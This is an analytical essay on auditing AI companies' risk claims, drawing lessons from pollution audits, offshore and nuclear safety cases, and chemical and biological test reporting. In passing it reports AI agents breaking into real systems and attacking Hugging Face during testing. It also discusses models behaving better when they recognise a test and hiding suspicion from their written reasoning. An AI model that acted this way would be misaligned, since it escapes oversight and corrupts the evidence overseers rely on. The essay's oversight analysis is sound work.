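An experiment in India tested whether changing who chooses and pays auditors makes them more honest. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked for two years with the environmental regulator in Gujarat. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid it directly.

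The researchers took 473 factories and randomly placed about half under new rules:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so a factory couldn't pick a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a factory couldn't withhold payment after a bad report.
- Independent engineers returned to a random selection of factories soon after the audit and repeated about 20% of the readings.
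- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other factories kept the old system, and the engineers repeated readings there too. Auditors at these factories reported that 7% exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Even if every violation they reported was real, they missed almost nine in ten violators. Their readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

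Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the factories under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives and not simply from using more honest auditors.

The factories' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest factories. If emissions followed a bell curve, this would move a typical factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The researchers measured pollution separately at the end of the experiment, so this result doesn't depend on the auditors' honesty.

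The re-checks make repeated dishonesty risky. If each false reading has a 20% chance of being re-checked, an auditor who submits five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having the engineers repeat at least one. But the experiment mostly tested the new rules together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

| | Gujarat's new rules | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Random assignment | Anthropic | Anthropic |
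| Who pays | Central pool | Anthropic pays no fee, but supplied free use of its models | Anthropic |
| Who repeats the work | Independent engineers, for about a fifth of readings | No regular arrangement | No regular arrangement |
| Who can act on a bad result | The regulator, which could close the factory | Mainly Anthropic | Mainly Anthropic |

By refusing fees, METR removes part of the conflict of interest that central payment removed in Gujarat. AI companies could adopt central payment fairly easily by contributing to a shared fund that an outside body controls. Random assignment would be harder, because few evaluators are qualified and a company will resist sharing its most valuable secrets with a group it didn't choose. As a compromise, the company could approve a short list of evaluators and someone else could pick one at random.

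A second group of experts could also repeat part of each evaluation, using the same private evidence but without seeing the first group's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose a permanent body to hold auditors to account, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of American financial auditors. Such a body would increase the chance of exposing a softened report even if companies still paid for their own audits.

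The results in Gujarat may not carry over fully to AI. Honest audits there went to a regulator with the power to punish factories, giving them a reason to clean up that AI companies mostly lack. Anthropic can carry on after an unwelcome review, although the publicity or the European Commission might change its mind. The engineers in Gujarat could also measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the result with a legal limit, which nobody can do with a verdict that misalignment risk is "low".

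### Auditing without settled standards

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks much of the talk about auditing AI companies is premature. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra would rather companies made their evidence public so that standards can develop.

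METR's reviews support her argument. METR based its verdict on Opus 4.6 partly on general impressions and the lack of bad news, and another competent group might have reached a different one. A certificate stating that a company had passed an audit for misalignment would suggest much more certainty than anyone has. Companies might also start to aim for the certificate, much like the "checkbox exercise" that Brundage and colleagues warn against.

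But her objection applies mainly to judgments about how dangerous a model is. Many of the claims behind those judgments are ordinary facts about a company's operations, and auditors could check them now:

- whether the filters run on every route by which people can reach the model
- whether a test environment has a connection to the internet
- whether alerts reach the managers who could stop a test
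- whether the company has done what its own safety framework promises

These facts mattered most in the failures that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026. The company has already written the standard for the last of them, though it may be vague.

Waiting for standards would also leave the incentive problem unsolved. Gujarat had precise legal limits on pollution and well-understood ways to measure it, but under the old system its auditors still reported most violators as compliant. Early reviews can also help create standards. METR's advice to let employees answer "<1% chance" is a small example of a rule every company could adopt for its surveys.

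For now, evaluators could certify facts separately and give only a reasoned opinion on the overall risk. Certifying a fact can be simple. An auditor who knew about Anthropic's contractor platforms could have sent a few test prompts that the filters should have blocked, and discovered that the filters were off.

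## Industries where a regulator must accept the assessment first

An operator cannot legally run an oil platform in British waters until the government's safety regulator has accepted its safety case, a structured argument that the platform is safe enough. Nuclear reactors need a licence on broadly similar terms, but neither METR nor Accenture can stop Anthropic from releasing a model. Oil and nuclear companies therefore have a much stronger reason than AI companies to produce a convincing assessment.

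### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

On 6 July 1988, night staff on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, tried to restart a pump without knowing that someone had removed a safety valve. Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, gives this as the probable cause of the gas leak that started the disaster. Pipelines from neighbouring platforms then ruptured, causing three more explosions. Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster* reports that 167 people died within two hours and 61 survived.

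Managers already had reports warning that a fire of this kind would be "almost impossible to fight". Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the managers had taken a "dangerously superficial approach" to safety (The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*). The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. One moved responsibility for safety from the energy department to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already covered most British workplaces. The energy department also oversaw oil production, and Energy Voice says some people saw a conflict of interest in its having both roles.

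Cullen also recommended safety cases, and regulations made in 1992 required one for every installation. In it, the operator has to demonstrate that:

- it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and evaluated the risks
- it has reduced, or will reduce, the risks to people to the lowest level that is "reasonably practicable"
- its management system is good enough to keep it within safety law, and people outside the normal chain of command audit that system regularly

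"Reasonably practicable" means that an operator can leave out a safety measure only if the cost and trouble would be out of all proportion to the risk. The operator has to prove this, so if the evidence is unclear, the operator must include the measure.

British chemical plants already had to send safety reports to the regulator, but those reports only had to contain certain information. In *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, Barrell (1992), who ran HSE's offshore division, explained why HSE wanted more from oil platforms. He argued that if the law makes an operator demonstrate that its platform is safe, someone has to decide whether the demonstration succeeds. California's SB 53 is closer to the older chemical plant rules. It makes AI companies publish summaries of their assessments, but no one has to accept those assessments before a model is released.

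Operators of new installations also had to submit a safety case at the design stage, so that HSE could see it while they could still change their plans. Existing installations had to have an accepted safety case by 30 November 1995. That gave HSE two and a half years from when the rules took effect to assess them all, and Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. pressing campaign to improve offshore safety* put the number at well over 200.

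The regulator had to grow quickly to do this. Its offshore division began in April 1991 with about 100 staff, had 226 a year later and aimed for about 400 by 1994. The government planned to raise the budget from £13 million to £35 million over four years. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) estimated that complying would cost companies far more, £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, or less than £7 million per safety case.

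### Whether safety cases made platforms safer

No British platform has had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Britain had been producing oil or gas offshore for about 21 years when Piper Alpha exploded. If such disasters happened at random once every 21 years on average, and nothing had changed, the chance of having none in the next 38 years would still be about 16%.

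Gas and oil leaks are a more useful measure because there are many more of them, and Piper Alpha began with one. HSE classes them as minor, significant or major. The counts below come from FABIG (a technical group on fires and explosions), Liability Risk and Insurance's *HSE figures on offshore oil and gas leaks*, and Energy Voice's *HSE admits more to be done as number of serious leaks rises*.

| Year | Major and significant leaks |
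|---|---|
| 2001/02 | 113 |
| 2008/09 | 61 |
| 2009/10 | 85 |
| 2010/11 | 73 |
| 2012/13 | 46 |

Serious leaks fell by 59% over eleven years, though not steadily, and major leaks rose in 2012/13 even as the total fell. The industry reported 255 potentially dangerous incidents in 2017, 67% fewer than in 2000/01, and no deaths at work that year (BBC's *Oil and gas releases continue despite North Sea safety improvements*). But around the thirtieth anniversary of Piper Alpha in 2018, HSE warned that operators had come "perilously close to disaster" in recent years (JPT's *Offshore industry has come perilously close to disaster*). In 2012 the Elgin platform had leaked for more than 50 days.

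It would be a mistake to give safety cases all the credit for the improvement, for several reasons:

- There is no comparable count from before the disaster. HSE's database of leaks was itself one of Cullen's recommendations and starts in October 1992, eight months before the safety case rules took effect.
- Many other things changed at the same time. Companies fitted emergency valves to pipelines under a 1989 law and redesigned their platforms. A new regulator took over, and Parliament protected workers' safety representatives from dismissal.
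- Much of the measured fall came long after 1995, when every platform already needed an accepted safety case. In those years HSE was also pursuing a separate target for serious leaks, 60 a year by 2007/08. The industry missed that deadline but came within one leak of the target a year later.
- Britain's oil output fell by about 60% between 2001 and 2012, so the number of serious leaks per barrel hardly changed. Leaks per platform may be the fairer measure, since an old platform producing half as much oil still has the same pipes.

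HSE tried to separate the causes by commissioning a survey of managers at 21 companies. Nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Of the other twelve, ten said the main influence was Cullen's report. Most thought the changes would reduce accidents, but only in the long term, and that no one could separate this effect from other influences.

HSE also reported "evidence of a substantial reduction in risk". It based this finding on risk figures in a limited number of safety cases, which the operators had written to persuade HSE that their platforms were safe.

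The survey is better evidence of how writing a safety case affected companies internally. Many managers said calculating the risks had helped them rank hazards, plan maintenance and find dangers they had not known about. They also complained about paperwork. Drilling companies had to write separate cases for identical rigs. Companies often paid contractors to do the calculations, so their own staff may have learned less.

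### How a nuclear risk assessment works

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must license a reactor before it can run, and companies applying to build newer designs must describe a probabilistic risk assessment. These assessments are the most developed attempt in any industry to add up all the ways that something could go badly wrong, which Anthropic does in words.

Analysts begin with initiating events, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. For each one they draw an event tree, which branches according to whether each safeguard works. They estimate how often a safeguard fails by breaking it down into pumps, valves and switches, whose failure rates they know from years of maintenance records. Every path through the tree that ends with the fuel overheating and melting adds to the core-damage frequency:

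Core-damage frequency = sum over all paths of (yearly frequency of the initiating event × probability that each safeguard on the path fails)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses outside power once every 20 years. Each of its two backup generators fails 5% of the time, and staff have a 10% chance of failing to restore power before the batteries run out. All of these failures would happen together with a frequency of 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 per year, or about once every 80,000 years.

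That calculation assumes the generators fail independently. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as bad fuel, the chance of losing both rises from 0.25% to about 0.7%. The frequency of the whole path then rises to about 1 in 28,000 a year, nearly three times as high. Analysts who overlooked the shared cause would miss this increase even if they had perfect data on each generator.

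The legal power to refuse permission was of little use at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. In March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and within an hour the tsunami it caused flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment. Three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site, but it had not acted on the calculation, and the plant's defences assumed less than six. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the company, its regulators and the government.

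### Predicted and actual meltdowns

Norman Rasmussen of MIT led the first full assessment of this kind, the NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. His team studied two American reactors and estimated that the core of a typical reactor would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

Commercial reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate there should have been about one meltdown. There have been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima. Together they damaged five reactor cores. The observed rate is one accident in about 6,700 reactor-years, or one damaged core in 4,000. The table compares the three accidents with Rasmussen's estimate and with the goals that advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency later set.

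| Core-damage frequency per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (goal for existing plants) | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 20,000 (1975 estimate) | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 (goal for new plants) | 0.2 | 0.1% |

So Rasmussen's estimate was probably too low for the world, perhaps by a factor of three to five. Three accidents are too few to support a firmer conclusion, and the comparison is a little unfair because Chernobyl was a Soviet design unlike anything he studied. American reactors alone have had one meltdown in about 5,000 reactor-years. Rasmussen's rate implies a 22% chance of at least one in that time, so the American record is consistent with his estimate. These figures leave out some smaller partial meltdowns, though, such as the one at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966.

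An estimate within a factor of five would be impressive for an AI company, but it took half a century and three disasters to check this one. A review for the NRC, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, had already found in 1978 that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its support for the executive summary in January 1979, two months before the meltdown at Three Mile Island.

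Rasmussen's study was more successful at identifying the sources of risk. Regulators at the time worried mostly about the sudden rupture of a very large pipe. The study found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk, and both played a part at Three Mile Island. Barrell similarly thought that risk calculations helped managers of oil platforms to rank dangers but could not replace engineering judgement.

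### The Nimrod safety case

A company can also write a convincing safety case that misses the most important hazard. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years.

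Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, investigated the crash for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for over 30 years, and treated the safety case largely as paperwork. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ, hired as an independent adviser, did not check the work properly. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air pipe, a danger from old changes to the aircraft's design. Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work on the safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the crash.

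The Ministry of Defence team that approved the safety case was also responsible for keeping the aircraft in service. Britain's energy department had a similar conflict of interest before Piper Alpha. A chief executive who accepts an AI company's risk report has the same conflict.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking even careful people to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias. They look for evidence that supports the conclusion and explain away the rest. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead, and she points out that there is little evidence that safety cases work better than other kinds of regulation.

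Defenders of safety cases reply that a regulator has to approve or reject the system either way, and that a written argument at least lets critics see which step is weak. Some have also changed the method to address worries about bias. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby want anyone writing a safety case to record the doubts that could defeat each claim, and to resolve them before relying on that claim.

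Writing down doubts helps only with the ones someone has thought of. Haddon-Cave's investigators found the hot pipe because they were looking for what had caused a fire. Anthropic's risk reports include a list of limitations and criticisms from its own model, yet in February 2026 nobody thought to question whether the company's biological filters were running on its contractors' platforms. Leveson's approach might have worked better, because someone trying to prove that an attacker could get unfiltered access would have had good reason to look at every way of reaching the model.

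### What carries over to AI

OpenAI now says it wants to work this way. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally these would be safety cases, although OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Requiring the documents during training is sensible because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a regulator that looked only at finished models would have been too late.

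The biggest obstacle is a lack of failure data. Nuclear analysts know how often pumps fail because thousands of similar pumps have been running for decades. AI companies are starting to collect figures for the first steps of an accident. For example, Claude broke into real systems in six of about 141,000 test runs. But nobody has data on how often such a break-in would lead to a catastrophe. Unlike a pump, a model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which would make the measured failure rate too low.

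AI systems also change much faster than oil platforms. A platform may stand for decades, so HSE could reasonably take two and a half years to assess the first safety cases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and a much more capable successor in September. A regulator working at HSE's pace would have been assessing models that nobody used any more. Delay matters less for a company's monitoring, access controls and test environments, which usually outlast any one model. A safety case could cover those and limit how capable a model can become before the company has to submit a new case.

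Governments have not decided how much risk from AI is tolerable either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the criteria for acceptable risk among the field's open questions, and finds that AI companies' emerging practices often depart from established risk management.

British regulators have such criteria for other industries. Under HSE's guidance, a worker should face at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year, and an industry should impose at most a 1 in 10,000 chance on a member of the public. A limit on each person's risk would be far too lax for a global catastrophe. A 1% yearly chance of an event that killed one person in a hundred would just meet the limit for the public, yet it would kill about 800,000 people a year on average. For this reason HSE has a separate criterion for large accidents, and considers it intolerable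 for a single site to have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of killing 50 or more people. A government could set a similar limit for AI now, but companies currently have no reliable way to show that they meet it.

Some of this also applied to the oil industry in 1990, when HSE had no database of leaks and too few inspectors. It created the database and added inspectors while the new system was being introduced. An AI regulator could likewise start with the operational facts that auditors can already check, and leave calculating catastrophic risk until there is more evidence to base it on.

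### What British MPs have asked for

Britain has no such regulator for AI. Its AI Security Institute is good at testing models, but companies cooperate with it voluntarily. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns in *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute sees a model before release, or that anything happens if its view of the risk differs from the company's.

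The committee names ten gaps in British law and makes recommendations for each. Several of the gaps are things the offshore oil regime already has:

| Gap the committee found in AI law | What the offshore regime has |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds | Risks as low as reasonably practicable, with the operator having to prove it |
| No safety evidence before release | A safety case before operation, and at the design stage for new installations |
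| No power to restrict or halt deployment | A ban on operating without an accepted safety case |
| Too little control over training and internal use | Safety cases that cover all activities on the installation |
| No compulsory reporting of incidents | A national database of leaks |

The committee also wants AI developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm. It believes the government, answering to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. Companies now mostly decide this for themselves.

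These powers would be limited. HSE can close a platform because it is in British waters, whereas American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading AI models. Britain could keep a model off its own market, but it could not stop a company from training one in California, and could do very little once a developer had released the model's files for anyone to download. The committee lists such irreversible releases as a separate gap. It plans further work on an international convention on AI safety, which Britain could promote when it leads the G20 in 2027.

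On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for AI: human control, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and using AI for good. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* and thought the principles echoed many of the committee's own. Burnham said people must be able to intervene when AI goes wrong, which could lead to a power to stop a model. But none of his principles would require a company to get permission before releasing one.

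## Test and safeguard evidence a reader would need

An AI company in Britain or the United States can release a model without a regulator accepting its risk assessment, so anyone who doubts the assessment's conclusion has to check it against what the company publishes. Much of that is test results, which mean little by themselves. If a model scores 59% on a virology test, a reader also needs to know how hard the questions were, how well a virologist would have done, how much effort the company put into getting a high score, and what score the company would have found worrying.

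McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned these needs into a reporting standard, with advice from 23 experts in government, industry, universities and civil society. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat (3 criteria), how the test was built and graded (9), elicitation (3), the model's results (3), comparison with people or other models (5), and interpretation (5). A company earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirements and a full point for meeting the criterion in full.

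The standard covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, in chemistry and biology, though most of it would also suit other subjects. It grades how well a company reports a test rather than how good the test is, so a company can earn full marks for a bad test if readers can see from the report that the test is bad.

Nine of the disclosures matter most to someone checking a verdict:

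| What to disclose | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Who might cause harm, how, and which of the model's abilities would help them |
| What would change the verdict | The results that would have led to a different conclusion, fixed before testing |
| Model version | Which version took each test, and how it differs from the released one |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, number of attempts, and limits on time and computing |
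| Safeguards active in the test | Which ones were on, and how hard testers tried to get past them |
| Uncertainty | Number of questions and runs, with a margin of error |
| Human comparison | Who took the same test, how many of them, and under what conditions |
| Time for interpretation | How long staff had between seeing the results and the release |
| Disagreement | Any dispute that could have changed the conclusion |

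### How three reports from 2025 scored

In spring 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published some of the most detailed test results then available, for their models o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the three reports with STREAM. The counts below cover each company's best-reported test. The totals differ because some STREAM criteria apply only in certain cases, such as when people grade the answers.

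| Model | Criteria met at least partly | Share |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The best reporting on each criterion from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, taken together, met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly and eight of them fully, so each company could have improved by copying the others. Google DeepMind gave margins of error for its virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. None of the three gave an example question, fully described its elicitation methods, or said what results would have overturned its conclusion.

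The comparison is a little harsh because the graders helped write the standard and published it only after the reports came out, but they chose companies that already disclosed more than most. STREAM gives every criterion the same weight, so a company that omitted only the three items missing from all these reports would still score 87% (20 of 23 criteria), although readers can hardly check a verdict without those items.

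Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for newer reports. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that tracks how completely developers report their tests, but the system covers only results that reach a shared database. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what companies disclose without using STREAM's criteria.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 shows some of what has changed. Anthropic now publishes margins of error for the virology test, which it didn't for Opus 4, and plots each outside expert's rating of the model separately. It also identifies the biological threat each test addresses, which matters because a student following a known recipe and a well-funded team without a world-leading specialist need different kinds of help.

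### Results that would change the verdict

A company that hasn't decided in advance which test results would worry it can explain away any score. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a company avoids this by telling the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, before testing begins, that it will raise its risk rating if at least three of five specified results occur. One is that novices do at least 30 percentage points better with the model's help, and another is that testers get past the model's safeguards at least 40% of the time. Reed and colleagues add that such a list needn't be binding, since a company may learn something during testing that justifies interpreting the results differently.

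A published threshold can still be useless if readers can't interpret it. Anthropic tested how much Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic would have treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant extra risk. Epoch AI's 2025 review, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, points out that five times 25% is 125%. Anthropic hadn't said whether scores could go above 100%. If they couldn't, no result would have reached the threshold.

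Companies can also discount a worrying result after seeing it. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of risk for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are fair, but the second already applied before the test, and a test can only reassure readers if the company dismisses high scores as inconclusive.

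Anthropic's evidence on novel weapons has a similar problem. In one exercise, five teams, each pairing biologists with experts in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. Those two did slightly better overall, but the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

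That seems relevant to whether the model can replace a rare specialist, which is the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic concluded that it can't, citing the model's poor strategic judgement, lack of new ideas and mistakes that only experts would catch. Five teams are too few to settle the question, and Anthropic didn't state in its account of the exercise what result would have counted against its conclusion.

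### Which version the company tested, and how hard it tried

Companies often test a version of the model without safeguards, because a refusal would hide what the model knows. This is sensible because an attacker might get past the safeguards. But removing them can also make a model less capable. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them.

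Readers can easily lose track of which model version was used for each test. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says that all the tests in its section on catastrophic risks used the final version, but two pages later it says that several biological scores came from an earlier version without safeguards. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology, though Anthropic doubts that this affected its conclusions.

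Elicitation can change a score even more. A model that solves a problem on 20% of attempts has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of solving it at least once in five attempts. A company could honestly report either figure. The higher one is the better guide to the danger if an attacker could recognise the right answer among the five; otherwise the lower one is. Readers can't tell which figure a company has published unless they know how many attempts it allowed.

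Companies may leave out details about tests and safeguards because publishing them would help attackers or rivals. McCaslin and colleagues propose letting a company give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, which would then state publicly what it has checked.

### One virology test in two formats

SecureBio helped to create the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used it for o3 in a format where the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio later recommended a harder format, in which the model must pick out every correct answer without knowing how many there are. Reed and colleagues compared the results:

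| Format | o1 (older model) | o3 (newer model) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| Pick every correct answer | 35% | 44% |

Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 knew no more practical virology than o1. The easier format probably hid the improvement, because a model that recognised one right answer scored as well as a model that recognised them all. OpenAI stated the format, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, so OpenAI wasn't concealing anything. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

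Readers need to know the number of questions to judge whether the nine-point improvement is real. If the test had 100 questions and each model took it once, the true difference could be anywhere from about −4 to +22 points, using a 95% margin of error, so there might be no improvement. With 1,000 questions, the range would be about 5 to 13 points.

The human comparison also depends on the format. According to Epoch AI, expert virologists took the harder version and averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. On that version, o3 scored about twice as high. Comparing the experts' 22.1% with o3's 59% in the easier format would exaggerate o3's lead.

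Even a small technical change can alter the ranking of two models. In 2026 Anthropic updated the software it uses to run this test, and Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 while Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and it is probably right, but a reader who saw scores from only one version might draw the wrong conclusion about which model was more dangerous.

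### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model that beats virologists on a written test may still be little help to someone doing laboratory work. The best evidence on this comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet and the leading AI models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people).

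Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The models' safety filters were off, so the trial measured how much the models could help an attacker who had got past them.

| | With AI | Internet only |
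|---|---|---|
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters: all three central tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Actual: all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Actual: growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The groups' actual results showed no statistically significant differences. Yet o3, one of the available models, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post for METR (2026) by a co-author of the trial. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Two in five participants with AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

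The result is less reassuring than it looks because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

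The setting could have biased the result in either direction. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a terrorist would have to build or get access to, but they also had only eight weeks and little practice with AI. The most important limitation is that the trial tested models from mid-2025. It shows that a high test score can greatly overstate how much a model helps a novice, but we can't infer from it how much the far stronger models of late 2026 would help.

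Companies can't easily repeat such a trial for every release. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, and companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. In a post for METR, the co-author proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests still predict anything. That would work only if a company can strengthen a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

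A trial is also more useful if people agree beforehand what its result would mean. The forecasters did some of this. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they would associate a fivefold improvement in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it connects a test result to a harm, which a benchmark score doesn't do.

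### Tests that models have outgrown or can recognise

Epoch AI argues that low scores on biology benchmarks are good evidence that a model adds little danger, but that high scores are ambiguous. By 2025, most public benchmarks were what researchers call saturated, with models scoring well above human experts. Anthropic still treats the expert average of 0.221 on the virology test as its mark of notable ability, although its recent models score between 0.55 and 0.59. Passing that mark is no longer very informative, so the company has to rely more on expert judgement.

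Test evidence is also weaker if the model can recognise when it is being tested. If a model would misbehave in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers would see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of runs. That is a fifth of the true rate, and more runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

To help readers judge how suspicion of being tested affected the results, a company could publish how often the model wrote that it suspected a test, and give the results with and without those runs. That rate would be a lower limit, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, so the absence of written suspicion is weaker evidence that it suspected nothing.

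### Time and disagreement

McCaslin and colleagues want companies to disclose how long their safety staff had to consider the results, because staff had only hours or days before some past releases. Readers can learn a lot from dates alone. For example, OpenAI confirmed GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating only two days before releasing the model.

Averages can hide disagreement among a company's experts. Three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 would help a weapon maker, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which is about a 3, and the third gave it a 0. Anthropic reported the split. A reader who saw only the median of 3 or the mean of 2 wouldn't know that one expert had found the model nearly useless. For dangerous abilities, the highest rating may matter most, since an attacker needs only one way of using the model that works.

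### What to disclose about safeguards

To judge a company's safeguards, readers need four things:

- **Coverage**, the share of traffic that the safeguards protect, broken down by each way of reaching the model.
- **The miss rate**, the share of dangerous requests that get through where the safeguards are running.
- **The false alarm rate**, the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block.
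- **Conditions of failure**, meaning the circumstances in which the safeguards stop working, such as an outage, a new jailbreak or a customer with an exemption.

The first two combine simply. If c is coverage and m is the miss rate, then

Share of dangerous requests answered = (1 − c) + c × m

If filters cover 99% of traffic and miss 1% of the dangerous requests they check, about 2% of dangerous requests get an answer. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1% reduces this only to 1.1%, because nearly all the remaining failures are on unprotected routes. These figures are correct only if attackers are spread evenly across the traffic. If they look for the unprotected route, the share answered will be much higher. Measuring the miss rate elsewhere could not have revealed the gap in coverage on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

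A company should also report a margin of error for its miss rate. If testers send 300 dangerous requests and the filters block them all, the true miss rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, unless the company banned the account first. The company should therefore say how many failed attempts lead to a ban and how quickly the ban takes effect.

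Readers need to know a filter's false alarm rate as well as its miss rate, because a filter could avoid misses by blocking every request. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous and the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. It will block about 100 harmless requests for every dangerous one it catches, and the company will be under pressure to loosen it. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a measure that accounts for both safety and usefulness.

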